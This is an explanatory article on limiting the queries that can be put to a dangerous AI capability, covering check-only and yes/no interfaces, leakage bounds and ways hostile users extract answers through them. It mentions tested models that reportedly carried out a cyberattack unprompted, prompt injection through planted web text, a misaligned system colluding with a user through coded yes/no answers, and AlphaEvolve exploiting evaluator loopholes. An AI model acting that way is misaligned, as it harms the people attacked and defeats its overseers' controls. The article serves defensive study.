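# Restricting how a dangerous AI capability can be queried instead of removing it

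## What it means to restrict the questions instead of removing the capability

An AI system can have an ability that most people would use well and a few would abuse. The system's provider may keep the ability but limit the questions users can ask. Users can then check whether a proposed answer is correct, get a yes or a no, or learn which of two options is better, but they cannot ask the system to produce the answer. Versions of this idea appear in database privacy, in proposals for AI systems that only answer questions, and in the way engineers build AI agents.

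The alternative, removal, means making the model itself lack the capability, either by filtering its training data or by training the finished model to lose what it learned (unlearning). Where removal works, no wording of a question brings the capability back, but honest users lose it too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, calls unlearning ideal in principle but technically elusive so far.

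Providers can also restrict who uses a capability instead of what users can ask, a policy that *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls differential access. In September 2026, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners access to its Astra model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). Later that month, Google held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

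Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which gave this family of controls its name, includes an example that distinguishes the options. Suppose a developer does not want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, vet users and turn away anyone who hopes to diagnose, or restrict the questions. With restricted questions, anyone could use the model, but it might accept only "should this person see a doctor today?" and answer yes or no.

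### One lock-opening system, four query forms

If a system can work out the combination of any lock from a photograph, that is its capability, meaning what it can do when nothing restricts it. Users reach the capability through an interface, such as a web page where they upload a photograph and read the reply. The query form is the kind of question the interface accepts and the kind of answer it returns. The provider can change the query form without changing the capability.

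Under open generation, users may ask for any output, including a complete solution. For example, a locksmith and a bicycle thief can both send a photograph of a lock and receive its combination.

In a candidate check, the user submits a proposed solution and learns only whether it passes. An owner who half remembers 4719 sends those digits with the photograph and gets back "opens" or "does not open". Someone with no idea of the combination has to guess.

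A yes/no query asks whether something has a given property, called a predicate. A candidate check is also a yes/no query, with "this solution works" as its predicate, but it has its own name because the user has to supply the solution. What users can find out depends heavily on who writes the predicate. If users may write their own, they can ask "is the first digit greater than 4?" and then any other yes/no question they think of. A fixed predicate is one that the provider chose in advance, such as "could a stranger open this lock within a minute?" The answer may be all a shopper needs. A thief can use it to decide which locks to skip, but still has to open the others without the system's help.

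A comparison query takes two options from the user and returns only which is better. Someone has to define "better", and the definition affects how much the answers reveal. For example, a system that compares photographs of two locks and returns which would hold out longer helps the user decide which to buy. But if it compares two combinations and returns which is closer to the correct one, the user can repeat the query until they can open the lock.

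An interface can also look narrow without limiting what the model can say. Shevlane describes how builders of a mathematics chatbot could put each user's question into a template of worked examples, one of which declines a question about an election, in the hope that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, would follow the pattern and answer only mathematics. The reply is still free text, so it could contain anything. Typed answers are stricter because software forces the reply into a narrow data type, such as true/false, a number or a choice from a fixed list. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all enforce answer formats on their own servers. At OpenAI, though, the caller supplies the format, so a hostile caller could specify a free-text field. Enforcing a format therefore guards against hostile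 users only when the provider sets the format and callers cannot change it.

At least one company, NVIDIA, has written restrictions of this general kind into its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy as recommending limits on the types of input a model can process, and on its autonomy and tool use. The passage is about making hazards more predictable and does not specify what form queries should take.

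### Whom the restriction should stop

People recommend narrow answers as a defense against three different dangers, and an argument that works for one often fails for another. Two of the dangers are categories from Shah and colleagues, who sort AI risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. These are misuse, in which "the user is an adversary", and misalignment, in which "the AI is an adversary", meaning that the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The third danger comes from text that neither the user nor the provider wrote.

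When the user is hostile but the system is trusted, the provider can assume that the answers are correct. The restriction has to stop the user from piecing together dangerous information from a series of correct answers, so it must account for the user's whole history of questions, including any asked through a friend's account.

In the reverse case, the user is honest but the system may not be. Forlini recounts an incident from July 2026 in which models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face without a human directing them. A system that can only return "true" or "false" to a person cannot carry out such an attack itself, nor can it send a persuasive essay or a hidden program. This is the idea behind Oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that affects the world only by answering questions. However, the restriction does not make the answers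 honest. If the system falsely answers "true" when asked whether a lock is secure, the owner may lose whatever was behind the lock because of that single word.

The hostile text case needs no bad intent from either party. A user asks an AI system to read a web page in which somebody has planted instructions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls this attack *prompt injection* and defines it as one that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. MeriTalk reports that NIST distinguishes direct injection, in which attackers type the commands themselves, from indirect injection, in which the commands arrive through outside data. Direct injection is the hostile user case. For indirect injection, a restriction limits what the planted text can achieve. If a lock manufacturer hides "rate this product as secure"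 on its website, and the component that reads the site can return only true or false, the text can cause a wrong rating but cannot make that component send an email.

A threat can involve both a malicious person and a misaligned system. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it. A user and a system that cooperate can use "yes" and "no" as a code for anything they like. The official meaning of the answers then stops mattering, and only the number of answers limits how much information they can pass.

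### How much an answer can give away

That number is usually measured in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, and a yes/no answer can never carry more than one bit. A choice from a list of eight carries at most three bits, because 2^3 = 8. Leakage is how much the answers together improve a hostile user's ability to reach the forbidden result.

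Leakage has a simple ceiling. Suppose a user wants to guess a secret and may first collect k yes/no answers. Then

chance of guessing with the answers ≤ 2^k × chance of guessing without them.

Receiving k yes-or-no answers can multiply a user's chance of success by at most 2^k. A user without the answers could toss a coin k times and treat the tosses as answers. With probability 1 in 2^k, every toss matches the answer the system would have given, and the user then does as well as someone who had the real answers. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008), a paper on making secret keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, proves more generally that an answer with at most 2^k possible values lowers the average min-entropy of a secret by at most k bits. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance that the best single guess is right.

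A random 40-bit secret has 2^40 possible values, so a blind guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. Twenty yes/no answers can multiply that chance by at most 2^20, raising it to at most 2^-20, or about one in a million. An attacker can reach this limit by learning 20 bits of the secret. *A New Approach to Practical Active-Secure Two-Party Computation* (2012) gives the exact chance of success for an attacker who learns s bits of a random τ-bit secret as 2^(s−τ), which is 2^-20 when s = 20 and τ = 40.

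Adaptive queries, which the user chooses in light of earlier answers, cannot exceed the ceiling. The coin argument holds whether or not the user fixes the questions beforehand. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved the matching result for deterministic systems, whose inputs fully determine their output. The maximum leakage is the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs an attacker could see while following one strategy. Twenty yes/no answers can come back in 2^20 different sequences, so they can leak at most 20 bits.

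The ceiling also applies to problems where no information is hidden. A large number, for example, determines its own prime factors, but the user lacks the computing power to find them. The user could guess the k answers by tossing coins, which takes almost no effort, so the answers improve the user's chance of success by a factor of at most 2^k over working alone with about the same effort.

It is only a ceiling, though, and how fast queries approach it depends on their form. Asking "Is the first bit a 1?" reveals a full bit of a random secret, and twenty such questions raise the chance of guessing the secret to one in a million. Twenty checks of whether a proposed secret is correct allow only twenty guesses plus a final unchecked one, so the chance rises 21-fold, to about one in 52 billion. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) reports that one check of a random 64-bit password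 yields on average about 3.5 × 10^-18 of a bit, against a maximum of one. The same check yields the whole bit if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities until the proposed password has an even chance of being right.

Averages like that one can mislead. Mestel repeats an example, originally from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, of a system that reveals its entire secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. On average, seven eighths of the uncertainty survives, which makes the system look safer than it is. The 2^k bound avoids this problem because it counts successful guesses directly.

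How much protection the ceiling gives depends on how many possibilities the user starts with and how much the user can observe. An ordinary four-dial lock has 10,000 combinations. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2^14, or 16,384, possibilities, so by then the bound no longer rules out the user finding the combination. If the system sometimes refuses, each question has three possible outcomes instead of two. If it takes longer over some questions than others, the delay is a side channel, meaning that it carries information outside the official answer, and it should be counted too.

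### Why the provider has to keep the weights

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who can bypass the interface. A model's weights are the numbers that define its behaviour, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, and an open-weight model is one whose developer has published them. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and ask it anything. A thief who had the lock-opening system's weights could run it on their own computer without the yes/no page.

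Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how, including which queries reach the model and how many. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. A restricted query form is a use control, so its effectiveness depends on the modification and reproduction controls.

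Shevlane argues for keeping the model on the provider's side because of the kind of information a model is. With plain facts, such as medical records, an owner can disclose some and withhold others. Model weights are more like know-how with many applications, good and bad, and he argues that partial disclosure can't limit people to the good ones. They know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had a fully working chatbot. Access through an interface lets the provider allow some uses and not others, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building.

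Hosting also lets a provider narrow its yes/no page or take it down if it reveals too much, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded file. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this advantage with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often irreversible by the time they are clear.

The more recent *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would likewise confine the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). By that standard, a narrow interface offers no protection once outsiders have the weights.

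Some systems have to run on the user's own hardware. Self-driving cars, for example, cannot rely on a constant connection. Developers can encrypt or obscure the weights, but Shevlane considers this difficult. Even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users can train a new model on the old one's answers. He suggests quotas to limit this copying. Narrow answers should also help, since a "no" gives a copyist less to train on than a page of text does.

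One objection is that restricting queries leaves a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Shevlane accepts this worry and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. A provider also controls only its own model. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable one, a hostile user can use that instead, and *Beyond the Binary* estimates that open-weight models take only a few months to catch up with closed ones.

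## Answering only whether a proposed solution is correct

In a candidate check of the digits 4719, the lock-opening system works out the combination from the photograph, compares it with those digits and returns only whether they match, keeping the combination on the provider's server.

Honest users often need only to check a solution they already have. An owner who half remembers a code has a guess to test, probably a good one, and a planner with a finished timetable can check whether it breaks any rules. The system is much less useful to a planner who cannot find a workable timetable, because it rejects each attempt without giving a reason.

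Anyone can check two proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, so a factoring system that only checked answers would add almost nothing to what people can do alone. Checking answers is more useful when people can't easily test them, as with someone who has a photograph of a lock but can't reach the lock.

### Guessing blind

If exactly one n-bit value is correct and the user has no idea which, each "no" rules out only one of 2^n possible values. The correct value is equally likely to come up at any point in the search, so the user needs (2^n + 1)/2 checks on average. That is about 2^(n−1), which doubles with each extra bit. A 40-bit secret would take about 550 billion checks on average, or 17 years at a thousand per second.

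This protection depends on solutions being rare, so a large number of possibilities is not enough. If M of N possible values work, a user who tries them in random order needs (N + 1)/(M + 1) checks on average to find the first. A four-digit lock with one working combination takes about 5,000 checks. A badly made lock that opened to 99 of the 10,000 combinations would take about 100. Scheduling problems can be like the badly made lock, because a school may have millions of acceptable timetables.

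### Guessing with a generator

A hostile user may have something better than blind guesses, such as a weaker AI model that produces plausible candidates. Suppose each of its attempts is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance that at least one of k checked attempts is correct = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each proposed solution independently has a 0.1% chance of being correct, 1,000 checks give a 63% chance of finding a correct one, and about 2,300 give a 90% chance. These odds don't depend on how many possible solutions there are. Even if a solution is a page of text, with far too many possible pages to try them all, 2,300 checks would usually be enough.

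Without the checks, the same user would have 2,300 candidates, two or three of them correct on average, and no way to identify the correct ones. A random choice would be right 0.1% of the time. The checks raise the user's chance of picking a correct candidate to 90%, even though the restricted system outputs only "pass" or "fail".

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems weak models solve when they can make repeated attempts. Models had up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in five sets of mathematics and programming problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks for fixes to real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with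 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt.

Their results on mathematical word problems show how much of this depends on the check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.44% in 10,000. When the researchers selected answers without an answer key, by taking the most common one or the one a scoring model rated highest, the extra attempts raised the success rate from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude from results like these that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not generating one. A check-only interface to a stronger system removes that bottleneck.

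The formula applies to a single problem, and the average success rate over many problems rises more slowly with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the chance of failure on a single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. They traced the slower rise in the average to a small fraction of problems on which each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports the size of this effect for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose attempts succeed 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would be expected to solve 96% of them. At the measured success rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

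How much this helps the provider depends on what the hostile user wants. Someone who needs a solution to any one of a hundred problems can try them all and keep whichever ones their own model solves, but someone with a single target may find that their model has no chance at it. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia family of models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, and they suspect the models had seen little code in training.

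### Partial credit

This section has so far assumed that a wrong candidate is reported only as wrong. Revealing which parts are right can make guessing much easier, as a six-digit lock shows. If the check passes or fails the whole code, a blind guesser may need up to 1,000,000 tries. If it confirms each digit separately, the guesser needs at most 60, because they can try up to ten values for the first digit, keep the right one and move on to the next. A seventh digit would raise the first maximum to 10,000,000 but the second to only 70.

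Returning only the total number of correct digits would hardly be safer, since the user could change one digit at a time and watch the total. A provider can also reveal partial matches by accident. If the software compares the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer when the opening digits are right, so the response time becomes a side channel that reveals partial matches to the user. Comparing all six digits before replying avoids this.

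Partial credit also helps a user who has a generator. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes a rough model of a hard mathematics problem in which a solution takes ten steps and the AI gets each one right half the time. The AI then completes all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. If the user could have each step checked before starting the next, a full solution would take 20 checks on average. A provider that wants to check only finished solutions therefore has to stop users from submitting the steps as separate problems.

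A numerical score is a more informative kind of partial credit, and a family of AI systems use such scores to search for solutions. One of them, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines language models with automated evaluators. It keeps a population of programs, each either a possible solution or a method of searching for one. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round starts from those that score well. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

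Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. The score could be useful even when a weak language model generated the proposals. On one of the simpler problems, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few dollars in total. That model could not find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

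The form of the score also mattered. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Scoring each arrangement by the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting how many touched, presumably because near misses also score well. The researchers report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when a problem lacks a smooth score. A bare pass or fail is the extreme case, because every candidate gets the same reply until one succeeds. Repeated comparisons between two candidates, however, can guide a search much as a score does.

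Since then, the part of such systems that generates solutions has become easy to get. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and notes that another, ThetaEvolve, matches the best known solutions to some problems using open-weight models. Newer systems add a strict check to the search. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, describe teams of AI agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents also proved the algorithms correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step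 of a proof.

Good evaluators are harder to obtain. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A provider that returned a detailed score for every candidate solution would give users what those experts took months to work out.

### Checks that pass wrong answers

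The coverage formula assumes a perfect checker. Real checkers sometimes accept wrong candidates, which limits how much a generator can gain from repeated attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests as the checker and a more thorough set of tests as the truth, and generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough ones than those from stronger models. Even with unlimited attempts, several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

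Iyengar derives an exact formula for this ceiling. In the simple case where the checker accepts every correct candidate and also a fraction f of the wrong ones,

share of accepted candidates that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates. An honest user whose candidates are right half the time can rely on a pass, since 99% of accepted candidates are correct. For a hostile user whose generator succeeds 0.1% of the time, only 9% of accepted candidates are correct, and more checks do not raise that figure.

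A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers is a defense only if the hostile user has to commit to one answer. A user who can test candidates elsewhere needs to try only about 11 accepted ones to find a correct one, compared with 1,000 unchecked ones, so the checker still saves them most of the testing.

False passes deter more when a failed trial has worse consequences. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this by giving a correct program a value of 1 and subtracting a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if nothing was deducted for the attempts themselves. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

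Iyengar's data suggest that a hostile user who consults more checkers will often fail to filter out the false passes, because checkers tend to make the same mistakes. When eight language models judged answers to a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of them.

Searching hard for solutions that pass a checker can also make the checker less reliable than it looked in testing. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in their evaluators, such as when an evaluator tested a condition only at separate points although it should hold everywhere. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers which are accurate, take few resources to run and can withstand this kind of search exist only in formal domains, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. In its simulation, however, even a checker whose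 scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality was useful. Picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates gave about half the improvement that a perfect checker would have given.

A proof checker has no false passes, so it imposes no such ceiling. A provider that makes the system behind the interface more accurate therefore serves honest users better, but also gives more help to a hostile user who has a generator.

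### When a check-only interface holds

A check-only interface gives strong protection when correct solutions are rare, wrong candidates earn no partial credit, checks are expensive or limited in number, and hostile users have no good generator of their own. The provider controls partial credit and the price and number of checks. The rarity of correct solutions depends on the problem, and whether hostile users have a good generator depends mostly on what other developers release.

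Charging for checks, or capping them, separates the two kinds of user fairly well. At a dollar per check, an owner with three half-remembered combinations pays at most three dollars, while a user whose generator succeeds 0.1% of the time pays about $2,300 for a 90% chance of finding a correct solution. But each doubling of the generator's success rate roughly halves that price.

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Chance of success within 100 checks |
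|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | 10% |
| 1% | 230 | 63% |
| 10% | 22 | more than 99.9% |

A cap of 100 checks would therefore stop most users in the second row but almost none in the fourth. A user can move down the table by switching to a newer public model, even if the provider's system doesn't change.

Repeated attempts at mathematics problems can quickly stop producing new solutions. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. One run solved 29% of them, and all 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would solve less than 50% of the problems no matter how many times it was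 run. It therefore seemed that someone using GPT-5 and an interface that only checks solutions could not get the remaining answers.

The next year's models scored well above that level. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the same three tiers of the benchmark and 88% on a harder fourth tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on the fourth tier in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% on that tier. The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable because a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. An answer key is also a checker, and this one had many flaws. Still, the corrections alone are unlikely to explain a rise from below 10% to 98%.

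Progress on mathematics does not translate directly into progress on a dangerous task, because a public model may refuse to attempt the task or may be worse at it. The provider would want to measure how often outside models succeed, but small probabilities are hard to measure. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing 100 tests in a row, but a hostile user who could check 2,300 of its answers would probably find a correct one. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a fixed number of attempts per problem cannot determine the success rate with more attempts per problem, however many problems the tester includes. To rule out a 0.1% success rate on one problem with 95% confidence, the provider would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row, and it would have to repeat the test for each new model that hostile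 users could get.

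## Answering only yes or no

Yes/no queries other than candidate checks do not require the user to supply a complete solution. A user with no idea of the solution can sometimes use these queries to build it piece by piece.

### Building a solution by asking whether one exists

Suppose a school has to place art, biology and chemistry lessons in the morning or the afternoon. Art and chemistry share a room, and biology and chemistry share a teacher, so chemistry can't be at the same time of day as either of the others. A scheduling system reports whether any timetable meets the conditions a user types in, but never outputs a timetable.

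The user asks whether any timetable works, and the answer is yes. The user then asks whether one works with art in the morning, and the answer is again yes. The answer is also yes for art and biology both in the morning, but no for art, biology and chemistry all in the morning. Chemistry must then be in the afternoon, so the user has a complete timetable.

This is a search-to-decision reduction, a procedure that finds a full solution using only yes/no answers about whether solutions exist. The textbook case is satisfiability, the problem of finding true/false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Hadzilacos (2025) sets out the steps in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*. The user first asks whether the formula has a solution. If it does, the user replaces the first variable with "false" throughout and asks whether the resulting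 formula still has one. If the answer is yes, the user keeps "false". Otherwise the user sets the variable to "true", which must be right because a solution exists and none has "false" there. The user then repeats this for each remaining variable.

With n variables, this takes n + 1 questions. A formula with 1,000 variables has 2^1000 possible assignments, far too many to check one by one, but 1,001 questions are enough to find a solution if there is one. The user also has to rewrite the formula for every variable, which takes time at most proportional to the square of its length. Regan and Sivakumar give evidence that this can't be reduced to nearly linear time, but quadratic time is practical on an ordinary computer.

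Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Hadzilacos notes that every NP-complete problem has a reduction of this kind. The same approach can find the best solution as well as an acceptable one. Suppose a system answers only "is there a round trip through these 50 cities that costs at most b?" If costs are whole numbers up to a million, the user can find the lowest possible cost in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The user can then delete the 1,225 direct roads between cities one at a time, asking whether a trip at that cost is still possible, and put back each road whose deletion makes the answer "no". The roads that remain form the cheapest trip.

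In all these examples, the provider fixed the predicate as "does a solution exist?" The user got around this restriction by encoding each new question in the input, either by adding a condition or by removing a road.

### Three questions about the same number

Now suppose a system can factor a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two 1,024-bit primes, but answers only yes or no.

If users can only ask "Is this number prime?", the answer for a composite number is "no", which doesn't reveal any of its factors. Users don't need the system to answer this question because, as Hadzilacos explains, there is a fast way to test whether a number is prime, though nobody knows whether there is a fast way to find its factors.

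If users can ask only whether a number they supply is a factor, they can test candidates one at a time. There are more than 2^1000 primes of the right length, so blind guessing is hopeless.

If users may ask "Does the number have a factor below k?" (not counting 1), they can find its smaller prime factor by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie. For 221, that factor can't be more than 14. The answer is no when k is 8, 11 or 13 and yes when k is 14, so the factor is 13, and dividing gives the other one, 17. For the 2,048-bit number, this method takes about 1,024 questions, or 17 minutes at one question per second.

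Users who are allowed to word their own questions can manage with fewer. The obvious way to factor an n-bit number is to ask for every bit of one factor, which takes n/2 questions. *Efficient Factoring Based on Partial Information* (Rivest and Shamir, 1986) reduces this to about n/3, or 683 for a 2,048-bit number. The user asks for the first 683 bits of one factor, then divides the number by this estimate to get the other factor to about the same precision. That leaves 341 unknown bits at the end of each factor, which the user can find with a fast method for solving such problems in whole numbers.

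Coppersmith (1996), in *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation*, proved that the first n/4 bits of one factor are enough to factor an n-bit number. For the 2,048-bit number, that is 512 bits, or half of the factor. A user who had learned them could quickly calculate the other half, which the provider might think was still secret.

Maurer (1995), in *On the Oracle Complexity of Factoring Integers*, reduced the number of questions further by asking about something more unusual. The method relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, which factor a number quickly if the user happens to pick a lucky curve. The user writes out a rule that generates a long list of curves and asks for the position of the first lucky one, one bit at a time. For any fraction ε above zero, however small, εn questions are enough to factor an n-bit number, provided the number is sufficiently large.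 The result doesn't specify how large, so it gives no figure for 2,048 bits. It also depends on an unproved conjecture, and Dąbrowski, Pomykała and Shparlinski (2019) class Maurer's algorithm as heuristic and Coppersmith's as rigorous.

Maurer also points out that a user can guess some of the answers. Someone who needs 512 bits could ask for 482 and try all 2^30 (about a billion) possibilities for the other 30, checking each guess by multiplying the resulting factors. A provider that caps the number of answers therefore has to set the cap well below the number a user needs.

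Maurer thought the result had no direct implications for security, because real systems contain no oracle that answers arbitrary questions. A factoring system that let users write their own yes/no questions would be such an oracle.

### Asking about ideas instead of numbers

A user can work out a number from yes-or-no answers by asking about its digits or repeatedly halving the range. But many of the things a provider might want to withhold are more like ideas, and the user has to think of a good question before a yes or no is useful.

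In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can work out a paper's main idea by asking yes/no questions. They used 200 published machine learning papers and six questioning models. Each model received a paper's research problem and could ask up to 100 questions. A second model, which had the full paper, answered "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a panel of three models scored each guess from 1 to 10. The first ten questions raised the scores by 1.3 to 3.2 points, and the next twenty by only 0.2 to 0.8. Three of the models gained almost nothing from the last 70 questions, but GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six, kept improving throughout.

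The weaker models mostly failed to think of good questions, although they could recognize one. A weak model scored more than a point higher after 30 rounds when it chose among questions proposed by four models each round than when it worked alone. Models also did better when given a survey of possible approaches that included the right one, which they then homed in on within a few questions. A hostile user who can get a list of plausible approaches from a textbook or another model can therefore use questions to choose among them, instead of having to come up with an approach. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one approach from a list of 1,000.

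In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku, ask the stronger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about each problem. Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but Opus could solve on standard benchmarks, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Most of the gain came from Haiku itself. When it answered its own questions, it solved 19% of these problems in school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered, and it did slightly better alone on competition mathematics. Having Opus write the ten questions as well as answer them raised the share of programming problems solved from 38% to 52%.

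Some newer models waste less of each answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which six models had to identify one document in a collection of Wikipedia abstracts. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, got a full bit from each question. They sometimes asked about a document's wording instead of its subject, which made it easier to split the collection in half. Two other models opened with questions that fitted only about a fifth of the documents, so they lost a quarter of a bit per round.

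A yes/no interface to open-ended knowledge currently reveals less than the maximum of one bit per answer. How much less depends on the questioner's skill, which the provider doesn't control. For formulas, timetables and factors, a short program can write perfect questions, so each answer can reveal the full bit.

### Making users ask everything at once

The procedures for satisfiability and factoring by halving use adaptive queries, since each question depends on the previous answer. A provider could ban this by making users submit all their questions together. Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe (2016), in *The Query Complexity of Witness Finding*, worked out what such a ban achieves in general. In their framework, the solutions are an unknown, nonempty set of n-bit strings, and the user wants to find any one of them. The number of questions the user needs depends on which questions the interface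 accepts.

| Question the user may ask | Questions needed if adaptive | Questions needed if fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Is this string a solution? | up to 2^n − 1 | up to 2^n − 1 |
| Does this set of strings contain a solution? | n | on the order of n² |
| Any yes/no question about the solutions | n | n |

Banning questions that depend on earlier answers makes no difference when users can only check candidate solutions, because a "no" gives no hint about what to try next. It also makes no difference when users can ask any yes-or-no question, because they can ask for all n bits of the numerically smallest solution in one batch.

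Preventing users from adapting their questions to earlier answers helps only when the questions are about a set of solutions, because the user may then mix up parts of different solutions. Suppose a lock opens only with 0000 or 9999. A user asks whether any working combination has 0 as its first digit, whether any has 9 as its first digit, and the same for the other three positions. Every answer is "yes", and the user can't tell that 0909 fails. A user who could adapt would learn that some working combination starts with 0 and then ask only about combinations that start with 0.

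The user can get around this by asking the same questions about many random subsets of the strings, hoping that one subset contains exactly one solution. Each suitably chosen subset has about a one in n chance of doing so, so the user needs on the order of n subsets and 2n questions about each. Kawachi and colleagues proved that no batch of questions can do fundamentally better. If the user doesn't know how many solutions there are, the answer to most questions about sets is nearly certain, "yes" when solutions are common and "no" when they are rare. In the case Kawachi and colleagues constructed, each answer carries only about 1/n of a bit on average, and the user needs about n bits, which takes on the order of n² answers.

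For a 40-bit solution, the ban raises the number of questions needed from 40 to some multiple of 1,600. An automated user could easily ask that many, but the increase could matter if the provider also capped answers at 100. To enforce the ban, the provider would also have to refuse a second batch of questions about the same problem, even from another account. Honest users couldn't ask follow-up questions.

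The ban is far more effective for some wordings than for others. If the factoring system accepts only "Does the number have a factor below k?", the answers to a batch of a million values of k place the smaller factor in one of a million and one intervals. This reveals at most about 20 bits of the factor, far fewer than the 512 that Coppersmith's method needs. But if users can also ask "Is bit 7 of the smaller factor a 1?", they can get all 512 bits in one batch of 512 questions.

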